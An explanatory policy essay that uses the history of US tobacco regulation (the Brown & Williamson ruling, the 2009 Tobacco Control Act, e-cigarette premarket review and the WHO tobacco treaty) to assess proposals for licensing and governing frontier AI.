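# Tobacco regulation as a model for governing AI: the FDA, the 2009 Tobacco Control Act and the WHO tobacco treaty

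## The tobacco lawsuits and the Supreme Court's 2000 ruling against the FDA

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading public-health officer, published a report linking smoking to lung cancer, but no federal agency had general authority over cigarettes until 2009. In the intervening decades, states sued the cigarette makers, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes under a 1938 law and lost in the Supreme Court, and the World Health Organization's members negotiated a tobacco treaty. Some people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence cite this history as a precedent. It involves a large and profitable industry, a harm that the companies long disputed, and officials who had to decide whether existing laws were enough.

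The main events run as follows.

- 1994: Mississippi sues the cigarette makers to recover what it spent on medical care for sick smokers. Most other states follow over the next few years.
- August 1996: The FDA issues a regulation (the 1996 rule) that claims authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco as devices for delivering a drug.
- June 1997: State attorneys general and the companies announce a national settlement worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would limit the companies' exposure to lawsuits and confirm a role for the FDA, and both of those need an act of Congress.
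- June 1998: The bill to carry out the settlement dies in the Senate.
- November 1998: The largest cigarette makers and 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement (the 1998 settlement), a contract under which the companies pay the states and accept limits on marketing.
- March 2000: The Supreme Court rules that the FDA has no authority over tobacco.
- May 2003: The World Health Organization's member states adopt the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (the tobacco treaty), which enters into force in 2005.
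- June 2009: Congress passes the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act (the 2009 Act), which gives the FDA the authority it had lacked.

The treaty came six years before the American statute, and the FDA tried to regulate tobacco before either of the big settlements, so the events don't form a sequence from lawsuit to statute to treaty in which each step prepared the next. The 1997 settlement included terms that only Congress could grant, and Congress did not pass it. The 1998 settlement was limited to what companies and states could promise each other without Congress, mostly payments and advertising limits, and it left the FDA's powers to the courts.

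### The FDA's claim

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines a drug to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Its definition of a device uses the same phrase. For decades the FDA held that cigarettes fell outside both definitions unless the seller made a health claim for them. In August 1995 it proposed a rule reversing that position. It received more than 700,000 public comments and issued the final rule a year later.

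The FDA's reasoning, which the Court set out in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (the full opinion is on FindLaw), had three steps. First, nicotine affects the body by altering mood, suppressing appetite and causing addiction. Second, manufacturers intend those effects, because any reasonable manufacturer would foresee them, consumers use tobacco almost entirely to get them, and the companies' own research showed that they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. In 1972, a Philip Morris scientist had urged executives to think of the pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". Third, a cigarette combines a drug with the device that delivers it, and the FDA believed it could choose to regulate such combinations under its more flexible device powers.

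The agency made fairly modest use of this authority. The 1996 rule banned sales to anyone under 18, required photo identification from buyers under 27, and confined vending machines to adult-only places. It restricted most print advertising to black-and-white text, kept billboards at least 1,000 feet from schools and playgrounds, and banned branded T-shirts and sponsorship of sports events. The FDA aimed these restrictions at young people because it had found that 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before 18. But the authority it claimed was much wider. In its briefs, the government contended that the FDA could ban cigarettes altogether if it found no reasonable assurance of their safety, and the Supreme Court majority later quoted that argument against the agency.

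Manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA in North Carolina. The trial judge accepted the agency's authority over tobacco but threw out the advertising limits, and put most of the rest on hold during the appeal. The appeals court then ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and on March 21, 2000 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four.

### The majority's four premises

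Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion applied the *Chevron* deference framework, named after a 1984 case. Under it, a court followed Congress's answer if Congress had directly addressed the question, and accepted any reasonable reading by the agency if the statute was ambiguous. O'Connor found that Congress had addressed the question and had excluded tobacco from the FDA's authority. She assumed for the sake of argument that a product can be "intended" to affect the body even if its maker makes no health claim, so the FDA's strongest evidence, the companies' documents, did not affect the outcome.

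Justice O'Connor began with what the 1938 Act would require of the FDA if it had jurisdiction over tobacco. Under the Act, a device is misbranded, and so unlawful to sell, if it is dangerous to health when used as the label suggests. The Act also sorts devices into three classes, and the FDA would have had to put cigarettes in the strictest, where a product needs approval based on a showing of reasonable safety. The FDA had documented more than 400,000 deaths a year from tobacco, and O'Connor reasoned that these findings would require it to take cigarettes off the market. The agency had already argued that a ban would be more dangerous, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal and turn to a black market. O'Connor replied that the Act's safety tests concern the dangers of using a product, not the effects of the agency's own remedies.

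Congress, however, had ruled out a ban. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, which required warnings, ended broadcast advertising, ordered reports on addiction and tied certain grants to state laws against selling to minors. All of them assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale, and the 1965 statute declares a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing the public. Because the drug law would have forced cigarettes off the market and Congress meant to keep them there, the Court concluded that the drug law did not cover them.

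O'Connor next considered the FDA's own record. The agency's predecessor had disclaimed authority over tobacco in 1914, and FDA officials repeated the disclaimer to Congress in 1965, 1972 and 1988. In 1977 an anti-smoking group petitioned the FDA to regulate cigarettes on many of the grounds the agency would adopt in 1996. The FDA refused and successfully defended its refusal in court. Congress passed tobacco laws against this background, and when other agencies tried to regulate tobacco, it cut back their powers. O'Connor concluded that Congress had ratified the FDA's position that it lacked authority. She said she did not rely on the many failed bills to give the FDA authority, or on the mere fact that the agency had changed its mind.

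O'Connor spent only a few paragraphs on the last premise, that in "extraordinary cases" a court may have "reason to hesitate" before it concludes that Congress silently left a question to an agency (LSU Law's *Reading a case closely* prints the passage in full). She reasoned that tobacco was a significant part of the American economy with its own political history, and that Congress would not have delegated such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion". In support, she cited a 1986 article by Stephen Breyer, who was by then on the Court and wrote the dissent.

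### Breyer's dissent

Justice Breyer's dissent, joined by three colleagues, began with the words of the statute. He argued that it covered cigarettes because they are intended to affect the body, which the majority had not denied. The companies had warned that so literal a reading would turn thermal pajamas into medical devices. Breyer replied that nicotine, unlike pajamas, acts chemically in the body, as a drug does.

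He denied that the Act would force a ban. Under the section on banned devices, the FDA "may" start proceedings, and other sections let it weigh the risks of a recall against the risks of leaving a product on sale. In his example, unregulated smoking kills 4 people in a group of 1,000, regulated smoking kills 1, and a ban kills 2 because of the black market. An FDA forbidden to consider the black market would have to choose the ban, doubling the risk to each smoker compared with regulation. He added that even if the Act did require a ban, that would limit the agency's choice of remedy but leave its jurisdiction intact.

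In his dissent, Justice Breyer found the later tobacco statutes ambivalent. Congress had never expressly given the FDA authority over tobacco, but it had also failed to pass several bills in the 1990s that would have taken away the authority the agency claimed, and a 1997 law expressly left the question open. Breyer thought the FDA had earlier disclaimed authority because it lacked proof that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects, proof it obtained in the early 1990s. To the objection that the question was too important for an agency to decide, he answered that voters also elect the president and would notice such a conspicuous decision.

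Breyer seems to have the stronger argument about remedies, since an agency that must ban a product plainly has authority over it. The majority's case survives because its parts depend on each other. The ban the FDA would have had to impose matters only because Congress had ruled one out, and the FDA's past denials of authority over tobacco matter because Congress had passed six statutes that relied on them. Without the forced ban, the case is mostly about an agency that changed its position, which O'Connor conceded agencies may do. The holding therefore depends heavily on facts peculiar to tobacco, though later courts took up the part of the opinion that does not depend on them.

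### The major questions doctrine

That part grew into the major questions doctrine, the rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. *More Major Questions Hypocrisy* (Leske, 2026) traces the doctrine's roots further back, to a 1980 case on benzene in workplaces and a 1994 case on telephone rates, but *Brown & Williamson* supplied the language. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) used the doctrine against a plan to cut carbon emissions by reducing coal's share of national electricity generation from 38% to 27% by 2030. The opinion quotes O'Connor's "reason to hesitate" and lists tobacco as the first example of an agency overreaching. The doctrine's role had changed since 2000, when the Court made two long arguments from text and history before adding that the size of the question shaped its inquiry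 "at least in some measure". In 2022 the Court required clear authorization, even if the statute's words could, "as a matter of definitional possibilities", be read to cover the agency's plan.

In a separate decision in June 2024, the Court overruled *Chevron*, ending the deference judges had given to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes (SCOTUSblog, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*). Judges must now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. The FDA lost in 2000 even though the *Chevron* framework favored agencies, so an agency making a similar claim now starts from a weaker position, whether or not a court applies the major questions doctrine.

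In the newest ruling, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute, which lets the president "regulate" importation, does not authorize tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, in a section that cites *Brown & Williamson*. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not join that section and reached the same result with ordinary tools of interpretation. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs, partly because they thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

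Commentators disagree about how much of the major questions doctrine is left. Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Barrett described her version as ordinary interpretation, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without the doctrine. Max Sarinsky, who had filed a brief in the case, counts the justices' votes in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* and concludes that the doctrine survives but is confined. On his count, a majority would apply it, if at all, only where the claimed power is unheralded, would transform the agency's role, and has great economic and political significance. Lower courts are applying the doctrine in the meantime. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine* reports that a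 federal court in Pennsylvania found that the administration's policy of detaining undocumented immigrants without bond hearings violated it.

The count of three probably understates the doctrine's support in cases about domestic rules. The dissenters objected to applying it to tariffs but accept it for domestic rules, so six justices still hold some version of it. Some of these justices might be more receptive to a measure that an administration could present as foreign policy, such as a control on exports of AI chips, than to a licensing rule for American developers.

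### Existing powers over AI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, tried to regulate cigarettes before the FDA did, under a statute that prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. In June 1964, months after the Surgeon General's report, it issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking is dangerous and may cause death. Congress asked the FTC to postpone enforcement, then in 1965 substituted a milder warning ("may be hazardous") and prohibited any other health statement on the pack, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

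If a developer advertises that a chatbot is safe for children when its own tests show otherwise, the FTC can pursue it for deception without a new legal theory, whether or not Congress had AI in mind when it wrote the law. In 2024 the agency brought a deception case against DoNotPay, which had marketed its product as a "robot lawyer".

Suppose the FTC ruled that releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without the commission's prior approval is an unfair practice. Some releases might meet the statute's definition of unfairness, which is a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. But the ruling would meet all three of Sarinsky's conditions. The FTC polices conduct and has no history of licensing technologies, so its claim to this power would be unheralded and would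 transform its role, and the economic stakes are obviously high.

O'Connor's other premises fit AI much less well. The FTC's test weighs benefits against harms, so a finding that a model is dangerous would not compel a ban. The FDA already reviews diagnostic AI software as a medical device, and doing so does not require it to remove useful software from the market. Congress has passed no series of AI statutes comparable to its six on tobacco. The closest is probably a law passed at the start of 2021, which directed the government's standards institute to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A company could argue that Congress chose voluntary measures, though an instruction to one agency is weak evidence about the powers of another. The FTC also has no eighty-year history of telling Congress that it lacks authority over AI, as the FDA had with tobacco.

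Of the four premises, only the one about magnitude applies strongly to AI. Under the Court's reasoning in 2000, that premise alone might not have defeated an agency. After *West Virginia* it could, at least if the rule were as ambitious as a licensing system. Bills that Congress failed to pass could also hurt an agency more than they did in 2000. O'Connor said the Court was not relying on them, but when the Court struck down a pandemic-era eviction moratorium in 2021, it held Congress's failure to extend an earlier moratorium against the government.

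In October 2023 President Biden used the information-gathering powers of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial capacity for national defense, to make AI developers report on the training and safety testing of models that used more than 10^26 computing operations. The order was easier to defend than a licensing rule because developers had to report but did not need permission. A challenger could still have objected that continuous reporting on one commercial technology is very different from surveying the defense industry. The courts never ruled on this because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as a new president can do when a policy rests on a predecessor's reading of an old statute.

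The Trump administration has since tried an approach that doesn't need a statute. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. *Brown & Williamson* is not an obstacle because the administration claims no authority that a court could deny it. But the administration also can't fine a company that stops complying, although the FTC might have a deception case against one that told customers it was keeping a commitment it had broken. The 1998 tobacco settlement didn't need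 Congress either, but it was a contract that the states can enforce in court. The tobacco companies signed it to end lawsuits that threatened to cost them more.

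## The 2009 Tobacco Control Act and proposals to license AI

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had none. The Act regulates cigarettes under a separate tobacco chapter of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, rather than as drugs or devices. That chapter has its own tests, so the FDA doesn't have to apply the ordinary safety standard, which would have forced every cigarette off the market. Under a clause near the beginning, courts may not treat the Act as "a precedent with regard to any other industry", but legislators can still copy it.

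### How the Act works

The Act created a Center for Tobacco Products inside the FDA and made the industry pay for it. If a manufacturer doesn't pay its fee, the law treats its products as adulterated and it can't sell them. Congress divided the fees among types of product and then among companies by market share. It didn't include e-cigarettes, which were still new in 2009, so the makers of older products have in effect paid for the review of their new competitors.

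A company needs the FDA's authorization before it sells any tobacco product that was not on the American market on February 15, 2007. The company bears the burden of proof in this premarket review, and the FDA must refuse if there is "a lack of a showing" that sale would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency has to consider the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco, and in particular whether the product will lead users to quit and nonusers to start. Its decision therefore depends on forecasts of behavior as much as on chemistry, and a harmful product can pass. Suppose an e-cigarette does a tenth of the harm of smoking, 100 smokers switch to it, and 300 teenagers who would never have smoked take it up. If one smoker's harm counts as one unit, the harm falls by 90 units and rises by 30, and the product passes. If 70 of those teenagers later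 move on to cigarettes, the added harm comes to 93 units and the product fails.

A product has an easier route if it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a product that was on sale on the 2007 date or that the FDA has already found equivalent. The new product must have the same characteristics as the predicate, or different ones that do not raise different questions of public health. The most dangerous products, cigarettes already on sale in February 2007, need no review.

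The FDA can also set product standards, for instance on ingredients or nicotine yields, and restrict marketing as far as the First Amendment allows. Congress itself banned fruit, candy and spice flavors in cigarettes, but exempted menthol. It also told the FDA to reissue the 1996 rule. The reissued version left out the ban on billboards near schools because the Supreme Court had struck down a similar Massachusetts ban in 2001, as the Congressional Research Service (2010) explains. Congress barred the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring nicotine yields of zero, keeping those decisions for itself "because of the importance" of them. The Act thus lists the decisions Congress reserved, which courts applying the major questions doctrine otherwise have to guess.

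### The record since 2009

In 2016 the FDA used a power in the Act to extend it to e-cigarettes, and it let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. Each combination of flavor, strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. According to the FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026), companies therefore applied for about 26.6 million products in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, with a single company accounting for over 17 million. The agency turned away nearly 25 million before scientific review, denied 1.3 million, and authorized 34 e-cigarettes. The Act gives the agency 180 days to decide, but NicQuid, an e-liquid maker that applied in 2020, received its denial in May 2024.

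The FDA had authorized 39 e-cigarettes by February 2026. All others on the market were illegal (Gromov, 2026, *The Majority of E-cigarettes on the Market are Illegal*), and many of them were cheaper, stronger disposables. Enforcement had helped create the market for these disposables. When the FDA cracked down on sweet-flavored cartridges, young users moved to disposables in the same flavors. Other makers switched to laboratory-made nicotine because the Act covered only products derived from tobacco, and Congress had to amend the definition in 2022.

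The FDA authorized its first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes in May 2026, which brought the lawful total to 45, according to HealthDay (2026). Their maker, Glas, had shown that smokers who tried its products often switched completely. But the agency's own memo, which Perrone (2026) described in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, found no statistically significant difference between the fruit flavors and tobacco flavor. The FDA did not require Glas to show such a difference because users must unlock each device, which made teenage use unlikely. The Act permits the FDA to consider this, but the agency was more lenient than it had been with earlier applicants, and Pharmacy Times (2026) noted reports of White House pressure on the FDA's commissioner before the decision.

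The Act's most ambitious measures against cigarettes have fared worse. Congress ordered picture warnings on packs, and an appeals court threw out the FDA's first set in 2012 on free-speech grounds. The agency issued 11 new warnings in 2020. A Texas court blocked them, an appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Texas court blocked them again in January 2025, partly because Congress had listed only nine. The FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2022, the Biden White House delayed it, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Days earlier the FDA had proposed to cut nicotine in cigarettes by roughly 95%, leaving the decision to the incoming administration. Adult smoking fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it had been falling since the 1960s, and it's hard to credit the Act with much of the recent decline when its strongest rules never took effect.

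### *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) describes the best-documented premarket denial, which involved two small companies that made liquids for refillable e-cigarettes, in flavors such as "Iced Pineapple Express". In guidance issued before the September 2020 application deadline, the FDA asked for valid scientific evidence but said it did not expect long-term studies, and it did not specify which studies would be enough. In July 2021 the FDA told its reviewers in an internal memo that an application would probably fail without a randomized trial or a study that followed users over time. A month later a second memo allowed other evidence if it reliably compared users of flavored and tobacco-flavored products over time. The companies had no such evidence, and in September the FDA denied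 their applications. It did not evaluate their plans for keeping the products from minors because, it said, no such restrictions had worked so far.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that the FDA had changed its requirements after the companies applied. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed most of that decision. In his opinion, Justice Alito considered whether the agency had changed position and, if so, whether it had given good reasons. He found the guidance imprecise but consistent with the denials. In it the FDA had called for rigorous evidence and warned that sweet flavors appeal to the young, and the agency was free to work out the details case by case. The justices sent back to the lower court the question of whether the FDA's failure to consider the marketing plans had made any difference.

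They also left open whether the FDA should have adopted its comparison test as a formal rule, with public comment. The Fifth Circuit answered that question in August in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), holding that a test binding on every applicant is a rule and vacating the denials before it. NicQuid's main office is outside the Fifth Circuit, but the Supreme Court has allowed retailers to challenge denials too, so a company can sue there if a local retailer joins its suit. The FDA's main test for flavored e-cigarettes is once again in doubt in that circuit, six years after the application deadline.

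An AI licensing law would face the same difficulty. Congress can easily require a regulator to refuse any model whose developer has not shown it to be safe, but someone still has to decide what evidence is enough. If Congress names the tests, they will go out of date. If the regulator develops them one application at a time, rejected developers will argue that it changed the rules on them, and after *NicQuid* some of them may win. Requiring the regulator to publish the tests through a quick rulemaking and revise them on a fixed schedule would probably avoid most of this litigation.

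### Did the lawsuits produce the Act?

Many commentators in 2026 expect lawsuits to do to AI what they did to tobacco. The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment are already here* reports that Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, and that more than 20 individual suits were pending against the company. Like the tobacco suits, the complaints allege that a company knew of a danger, gave weak warnings and advertised its product as safe. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2026) predicts that control of AI will come from legal liability, "if it is to come at all".

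Lawsuits can cost a company money and change how it behaves, but the tobacco suits were a slow way to get a statute. The Act came eleven years after the 1998 settlement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), similar bills passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, but neither became law. The Bush administration threatened to veto the 2008 bill, while the Obama administration strongly supported the 2009 version. The 2008 election explains the Act's timing better than any verdict does. The settlement may have caused some of the delay, because it ended the states' suits, which removed much of the pressure on Congress, and gave the states yearly payments that rise and fall with cigarette sales.

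The suits did give Congress evidence. The Act's last three findings come from a 2006 ruling in the Justice Department's own case against the companies. The judge found that they still marketed to young people, that they had sharply increased promotional spending after the 1998 settlement, and that they had designed cigarettes to sustain addiction while concealing their research. Congress used the ruling as a source of facts and as proof that the settlement had not been enough. Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the greatest effect of the tobacco cases was cultural, which fits this history. If AI companies settle early, as Character.AI did in five cases in January 2026, fewer internal documents will become public, and legislators will have less evidence to use.

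### Philip Morris and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the Act and had backed FDA regulation since the early 2000s. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed the bill. Opponents called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, arguing that advertising limits would protect the best-known brand, that premarket review would burden newcomers more, and that the 2007 cutoff let Marlboro stay on sale without review. When several companies sued in August 2009 to overturn the marketing limits, Philip Morris did not join them.

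The large health charities and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated with Philip Morris over the bill, replied that people should judge it by the powers it gave the FDA. Cigarettes were then subject to less federal control than most foods, and a bill that every tobacco company opposed had little chance in Congress.

The opponents seem to have been right about barriers to entry. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024 the FDA authorized only two cigarettes through full premarket review, and the authorized e-cigarettes include brands such as Juul and Vuse, whose owners can pay for clinical studies. But illegal disposables flooded the e-cigarette market, so the incumbents were not protected there. Keeping new cigarettes off the market also hardly harms public health. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because few people lose anything when a new cigarette brand fails to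 appear, whereas a rule that kept out a cheaper or safer AI model could do real damage.

### From drug approval to AI licensing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency for powerful AI models to a Senate committee in May 2023, and the FDA soon became the usual comparison. The writers who developed it were thinking more of drugs than of tobacco. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that companies produce evidence about their products because the FDA controls access to the market. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined approval regulation as a license that depends on a minimum of experiments, and found that it fits frontier AI poorly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst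 harms, and many parties alter a model after its developer releases it.

For a while, politics moved away from licensing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on such measures because nothing stronger felt possible. He wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had changed what felt possible.

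Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, though it warns against overly broad regulatory power. Quartz (2026) reported that the rules would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Independent evaluators would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. OpenAI had published a plan eight days earlier, but only Anthropic's resembles premarket review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the main difference between the plans is that OpenAI's evaluator can't stop a release, and likens Anthropic's version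 to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

### A substantially equivalent model

Leading developers now update their models every month or two, so a licensing system would need a shortcut for small changes. The one used for tobacco would not work well. Training changes a model's internal parameters, so no newly trained model has the same characteristics as its predecessor. The regulator would have to decide whether the differences raise new questions, and it couldn't do that from a description of the product. Two cigarettes with the same tobacco, paper and filter will affect the body in much the same way, but two models with the same design may differ greatly if one was trained for longer. The regulator would have to test the new model for dangerous abilities, and those tests make up most of a full review anyway.

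Chains of predicates would make things worse. If a developer released a new version each month, each 8% more capable than the last at some dangerous task, every version might pass as equivalent to the one before. After a year the model would be about two and a half times as capable at that task as the one the regulator had reviewed. Measuring every version against a single, fully reviewed model would prevent this. That reference model would need replacing often, though, because under a fixed cutoff date like February 2007, current models would soon all be too different from it to count as equivalent.

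The FDA's rules for AI in medical devices offer a better starting point. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a described range of changes and then make those changes without a new application. This works when developers can predict what an update will do. For frontier models they often can't, so the approval would have to set limits on measured abilities and require a new review when a model exceeds them.

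### Which state laws survive

The Act's clause on state law, which the FDA reproduces as *Section 916 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, has three parts. The first lets states, cities and tribes go further than federal law, including by banning sales. The second forbids states and cities to set their own requirements on certain subjects, including product standards, premarket review, labeling and manufacturing. The third exempts requirements concerning sale, use, advertising or reports to the state from that prohibition. Massachusetts and California have used this power to prohibit the sale of menthol cigarettes, which the FDA has failed to do nationally. R.J. Reynolds argued that a similar sales ban in Los Angeles County was really a product standard, and lost. A separate provision leaves state product-liability law alone.

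In AI, the dispute is over preempting state laws without a federal system to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) points out that injured users can still sue despite the order, and a president can't repeal state statutes without help from Congress or the courts.

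If Congress followed the tobacco act, federal law would govern the testing and release of frontier models, while states could still restrict chatbots for children or AI in therapy. SB 53 would be a borderline case. Its incident reports resemble the "information reporting to the State" that the tobacco clause protects, but its safety frameworks look more like manufacturing standards, which the clause preempts. The strongest argument for preemption is that developers would have one set of rules for building a model. States could still act if the federal regulator did not.

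### AI companies that ask for regulation

Anthropic's requests have grown since June. In October the press reported on a draft bill from the company, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Under the plan, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for a regulator serving the industry instead of the public.

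Philip Morris faced the same charge, but the tobacco rules weighed most on small companies with new products, whereas Anthropic's June thresholds would exempt small developers and bind Anthropic and its largest rivals. A challenger would still face the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. The split among tobacco companies showed which of them expected to gain from regulation. Agreement among the AI leaders makes it less likely that one is using regulation against the others, and somewhat more likely that together they would benefit at the expense of newcomers.

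In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies want to escape ordinary law through a regulator of their own, preemption of state laws and immunity from antitrust law. Teachout would rather strengthen liability and add safety laws, with state attorneys general and private plaintiffs enforcing them, so that enforcement could continue even if the industry captured federal regulators.

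The 2009 Act counters part of this argument by showing that licensing does not require the other exemptions. It created a specialist regulator while preserving product-liability suits and much of the states' power, and it gave the companies no antitrust immunity. Teachout also expects the threat of liability to prevent much of the harm in advance, because investors won't fund a company that admits its product might cause a catastrophe. But investors financed cigarette makers through decades of lawsuits, and in November 2026, two months after Teachout's article, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

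## The 2003 tobacco treaty and proposals for an AI treaty

The 2009 Act applies only in the United States, and most smokers live elsewhere. In the 1990s, smoking was declining in rich countries while a few multinational companies used freer trade and investment to expand in developing countries and eastern Europe. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded by using the treaty-making power in its constitution for the first time, as the legal scholar Burci explains in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2020).

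In 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, decided to write a framework convention on tobacco. A framework convention sets general duties, creates a standing decision-making body, and leaves the detail to later agreements called protocols. The Assembly took the idea from environmental law, where a general 1985 convention on the ozone layer had led within three years to a protocol limiting particular chemicals. This format was a compromise between health officials who wanted binding law and governments with large tobacco interests, which would not have accepted strict obligations at once.

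The formal negotiations ran for six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, and about 170 countries attended at least one. The first four sessions produced almost no agreed text. Many delegates were health officials who had never negotiated a treaty and refused to weaken provisions they considered essential, and other delegations used the impasse to propose weak alternatives. In 2002 the chairman broke the deadlock with his own draft. According to Geneva Health Files, China, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United States did not support the convention, but it ended up stronger than its sponsors had first intended. The health officials, however, gave up an advertising ban that would have bound every country. The Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005, after 40 countries had ratified it.

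### What the treaty requires

The main duties concern five subjects.

- Tax: The treaty recognizes that higher prices reduce smoking, but it mostly leaves tax policy to each government.
- Smoke-free places: Governments must protect people from tobacco smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport.
- Warnings: Packs must carry health warnings over at least 30% of their main surfaces, and governments must prohibit misleading terms such as "light" and "mild".
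- Advertising: Governments have five years to ban all tobacco advertising and sponsorship, or to restrict it as far as their constitutions allow.
- Illicit trade: Governments must act against smuggling and counterfeiting.

A government could do nearly all of this without a treaty. But according to Burci, an agreed international benchmark helps governments resist industry pressure, and a treaty obligation helps health ministries win money and support from the rest of their governments.

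The parties meet every two years as a conference of the parties, which has adopted eight sets of guidelines. These aren't binding, but the parties agree on them by consensus, so courts can treat them as evidence of what the treaty means. The conference has been much slower to produce protocols. Early on, some delegates expected to negotiate several alongside the treaty. The only one so far, on illicit trade, took almost four years to negotiate. The conference adopted it in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018, more than thirteen years after the treaty did. By January 2020, the protocol had 58 parties and the treaty had 181.

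The treaty has no penalties for governments that fail to comply. Governments report on their own progress, and under the article on disputes they need only settle their differences peacefully. They can also choose to accept compulsory arbitration, but none had done so by 2020.

The treaty now has 183 parties, covering more than 90% of the world's population, according to the European Commission's *Overview of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. The United States signed in 2004 but is not a party, and no president has sent the treaty to the Senate. During the negotiations, American delegates argued that they could not win approval at home without the right to file reservations, which exempt a country from particular clauses, but the final text forbids them.

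Many parties have done less than they promised. In March 2026, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* counted at least 110 countries and jurisdictions with picture warnings on half the pack or more, but only 79 countries with comprehensive smoke-free laws and 68 with comprehensive advertising bans.

### Did the treaty reduce smoking?

Gravely, Giovino and colleagues compared 126 countries in a 2017 article in *The Lancet Public Health*. They found that smoking had fallen further in countries that had fully implemented more of the treaty's main measures.

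Two years later, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, tested whether the treaty had changed global cigarette consumption. They collected data from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for over 95% of the world's consumption. In one test, they found no significant shift after 2003 in the yearly change in cigarettes per adult. In another, they used each country's economy, politics and tobacco industry to predict consumption without the treaty. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted, but this difference was well within the model's margin of error.

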